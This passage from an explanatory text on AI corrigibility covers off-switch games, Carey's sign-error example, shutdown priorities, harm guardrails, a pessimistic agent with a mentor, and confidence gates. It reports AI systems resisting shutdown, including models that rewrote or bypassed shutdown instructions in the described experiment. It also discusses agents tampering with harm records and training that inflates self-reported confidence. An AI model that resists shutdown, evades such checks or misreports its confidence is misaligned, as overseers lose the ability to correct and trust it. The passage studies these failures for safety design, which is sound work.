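| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Waiting is best if the error rate is below |
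|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the overseer overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, for each extra point of value. With a perfect overseer and a mean value of 5 points, waiting gains 1.98 points if the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.004 if it is 2. In the second case, even a tiny penalty for bothering the overseer would outweigh the gain.

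If a system defers only because it is ignorant of what people want, it will stop deferring once it has learned enough, or thinks it has. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their game, where the overseer's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

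Making the robot permanently unsure is not a good solution. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when more actions were available.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a system should defer less as it becomes more certain of its goals. One side argues that obeying a mistaken person can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The other side argues that people most need an off switch when the system is certain but wrong, and such a system has as little reason to defer as one that is certain and right.

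Differences in information can also weaken deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the system and the person each see only part of the situation, the system may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the disk agent may have seen a warning that the disk will fail tonight, while the owner, who has not seen it, would refuse to let the agent move any files. A system can always defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, but giving the person somewhat more information does not always make the system more willing to defer.

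### When the system's beliefs are wrong

The case for deference in the off-switch game also assumes that the system's beliefs about what people want are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error breaks this assumption. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system learns a person's goals from their behavior.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50 points, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the person knows which value is correct. One system in ten has a sign error that turns −50 into +54. A system with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases, the system has the error and the action is harmful. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, and no other case is worth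 more than 2, so the average is negative.

An off button does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty system assigns a value of 0 to being off, and both values it considers possible for the risky action are higher. It is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it rates ignoring the button as better in either case.

Hard-coding obedience to the button solves this version of the problem. The person recommends the safe action and presses the button if the system takes the risky one, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the faulty system can avoid the button. Carey also considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the system would otherwise have received, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button brings a slight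 loss or a slight gain.

In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a partial safeguard in which the system follows orders for a trial period and then checks whether its model of the person predicts those orders well. Carey objects that a system able to handle only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

Carey's cases show that a posterior is not enough if the right goal is missing from it. Even in a thousand samples drawn from the faulty system's beliefs, the risky action would never be harmful. Carey built these cases to produce a failure, so they do not show how common such errors are.

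### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original argument. It models a system that uses a person's stated preferences to learn what they want, and proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the system will accept supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this result in 1,000 simulations, with the system learning from 30 noisy preferences in each. The system never deferred when it used a single best estimate of the person's goals, but it sometimes did with each of three approximations to the posterior, and the choice among them made little difference. This is encouraging for designers who can compute only a crude approximation. But uncertainty is necessary rather than sufficient for deference here, and it still shrinks as the system learns.

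The argument for incomplete preferences comes closer to answering the objection that deference fades. When a person cannot compare two options, her choices between them may change. A system that treats these changes as mistakes, and is certain of its own estimate, has a reason to bypass her. If she can instead say that the options are incomparable, she no longer appears to be making mistakes.

If a person leaves some options unranked, the system could have a lasting reason to ask her, since collecting more data would not rank them. The managers' choice between a risk to the payroll and a need for space might be one such case. However, Benavoli and colleagues prove only that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, so the system can defer but does not have to. If the person makes real mistakes and the system is certain of its estimate, deferring is still worse.

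For shutdown, the system instead follows a strict priority, comparing its options on obedience first and using the task score only to break ties. Adding a bonus for obedience to the task score would work less well. With 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and 10 for each completed task, eleven unfinished tasks are worth more than obeying. An infinite bonus would give every obedient option the same score, however many tasks it completes, because adding 10 points to infinity changes nothing.

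The obedience score must also depend on whether the system has been told to shut down, because a system that always prefers to stay on will try to prevent shutdown, and one that always prefers to be off will try to cause it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the higher score to being off after a shutdown instruction and to staying on otherwise. They warn that a system may not learn this pattern from examples of people's preferences, so they recommend building it in.

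*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers agents that can be shut down, can tamper with their own rewards and can cause a catastrophe. It proves that no single reward score can make such agents meet all five of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every situation. It proposes separate scores ranked in a strict order, with safety first.

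A strict priority does not fade as the system learns, because it does not depend on uncertainty. However, the system must receive the instruction. If an agent could filter its own messages to block the instruction, the rule would favor staying on, so designers would also need to protect the channel. Benavoli and colleagues add that strict priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. A car that put "do not kill" above everything else might not drive at all, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They leave how to implement their scheme to future work.

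### Blocking actions that might be harmful

The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues does not rely on the agent's willingness to accept correction. As in the committee example, the simple version blocks an action if the theory τ̃ with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm makes harm too probable. With enough independent observations,

P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

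where x is the situation together with the proposed action.

An agent's observations are not independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every step:

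P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ) among the theories kept

This requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory must therefore be among those the system considers. Suppose the disk agent has five theories about the backups:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that deletion does harm | Share of combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses them | 50% | 1% | 1.00 |
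| Staff occasionally restore a file | 30% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Another team copies them every quarter | 15% | 5% | 0.16 |
| Auditors need them every year | 4% | 60% | 0.04 |
| A court case depends on them | 1% | 95% | 0.01 |

A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the deletion if it used the average chance of harm, which is 5.2%. The simple version of the guardrail picks the theory about auditors and blocks the deletion. With α = 0.1, the version for dependent data keeps only the first three theories, puts the chance of harm at no more than 5% and allows the deletion. With α = 0.02, it also keeps the theory about auditors and blocks the deletion.

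The guarantee may require a much smaller α. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the designers want to be 95% sure that the bound holds, α must be below 0.0005. In practice, the designers do not know this prior probability because they do not know which theory is true.

A Bayesian neural network with a few posterior samples could easily miss plausible theories that predict harm. If each sample represented one theory drawn from the table, 20 samples would include the theory about auditors 56% of the time and the theory about the court case only 18% of the time. A cautious guardrail therefore has to search for such theories, not just draw samples and use the worst prediction among them.

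Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Each action had a fixed average reward, which the agent had to learn, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward on any turn was too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward.

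Between these extremes, the cautious bound performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The average also prevented every explosion when the limit was strict enough. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound, although a game with so few possibilities may not include the rare theories that the bound is meant for.

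Limits on single actions also allow risk to build up over many actions. Even a guardrail that used the true chance of harm let many games end in explosions when its limit was 10%, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. If the disk agent made 200 deletions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, it would have an 18% chance each day of making at least one harmful deletion.

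Another problem is that the system learns about harm from records. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes a *report* of harm predict the same data, so no amount of such data can show which is right. Under the second theory, an agent that blocked complaints about deleted files would look harmless. A small α would probably keep both theories in the set, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the right theory counts tampering as harm.

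Bengio and colleagues do not yet have an efficient way to estimate the posterior over rich theories or to find the pessimistic ones while the agent is running. A complete theory of the agent's surroundings may be too large to use. They also need a source of data about harm and a way to turn a written description of harm into probabilities. They have not established a limit on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions. A neural network that estimated the bound would also make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the network underestimates.

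### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious and can also ask for help. It works as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among these models.
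3. It draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's estimated reward beats the worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero for every plan, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of it asking the mentor falls to zero. Deference therefore fades here too, but the safety result does not depend on it.

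For any event that has never happened, such as the loss of the company's only payroll archive, one of the agent's possible models matches the real world until the event and gives zero reward forever afterward. Until the event happens, this model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

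The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the "disaster" model relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.995%. The agent must then consider almost everything it believes possible. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

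The designers do not have to describe the event in advance or even recognize it when it happens, but the protection covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor has already destroyed one payroll archive, the theorem no longer protects against destroying archives in general. The designers must also trust the mentor not to cause the disaster.

The agent can improve on its mentor's choices instead of only imitating them. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, though one gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more often than the mentor does, however pessimistic the agent is.

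Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, and their performance results hold only in the limit of infinite time. Later work applied the idea to guardrails. Bengio and colleagues rank theories for dependent data using a variant of a 2022 theorem by Cohen and colleagues.

### Failures that a confidence gate cannot detect

A confidence gate is much simpler than these designs and has none of their guarantees. It cannot catch a system that is confidently wrong, such as the network that ignored the legal hold or Carey's system with the sign error.

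Uncertainty can also trigger deferral too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that an agent's uncertainty score should be judged partly by whether it rises while recovery is still possible. Suppose the disk agent deletes an index that lists the owner of each backup, then becomes unsure whom to ask about the backups. Its uncertainty score is accurate at both steps, but the deletion has made the owners much harder to find.

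A system can also fail by exceeding its authority, even when it is right about the facts. The disk agent might be 99.9% sure, correctly, that nobody needs a folder, but only the records manager may approve its deletion. More posterior samples would only make the agent surer. The designers need a separate check on permissions, preferably in a program the agent cannot change.

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues describe in simplified form, shows why the check should be outside the model. The experiment gave a language model three tasks and warned it that starting the next task would trigger its shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence,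 than when it was in the user's message.

A gate might have helped if a model was unsure whether the instruction applied to it. It would not have stopped a model that understood the instruction and was confident it could finish the tasks by bypassing it. The description does not include the models' confidence, so it is unclear which case was more common. Denying the models permission to edit the shutdown mechanism would have prevented that kind of bypass in either case.

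Training can also distort the score that the gate uses. Suppose the disk agent reports its own confidence and may act only if it reports at least 90%. During training it gets 1 point for a correct action, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for deferring. Acting then scores better on average than deferring whenever the agent's true chance of being right is above 75%. Training therefore rewards the agent for reporting at least 90% in all these cases, which lowers the gate's real threshold from 90% to 75%.

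A penalty of 9 points would make the two thresholds match. But if the designers also subtracted 0.2 points for each deferral, to discourage unnecessary questions, the real threshold would fall to 88%.

If the agent has learned to report 95% for every case above 75%, recalibrating the scores afterward cannot separate those cases, because they all have the same score. The designers could instead calculate confidence separately, for example from posterior samples, and keep that score out of the training reward. They would still need to compare it with real outcomes after each round of training, because the agent may have learned to favor actions for which the score is too high.
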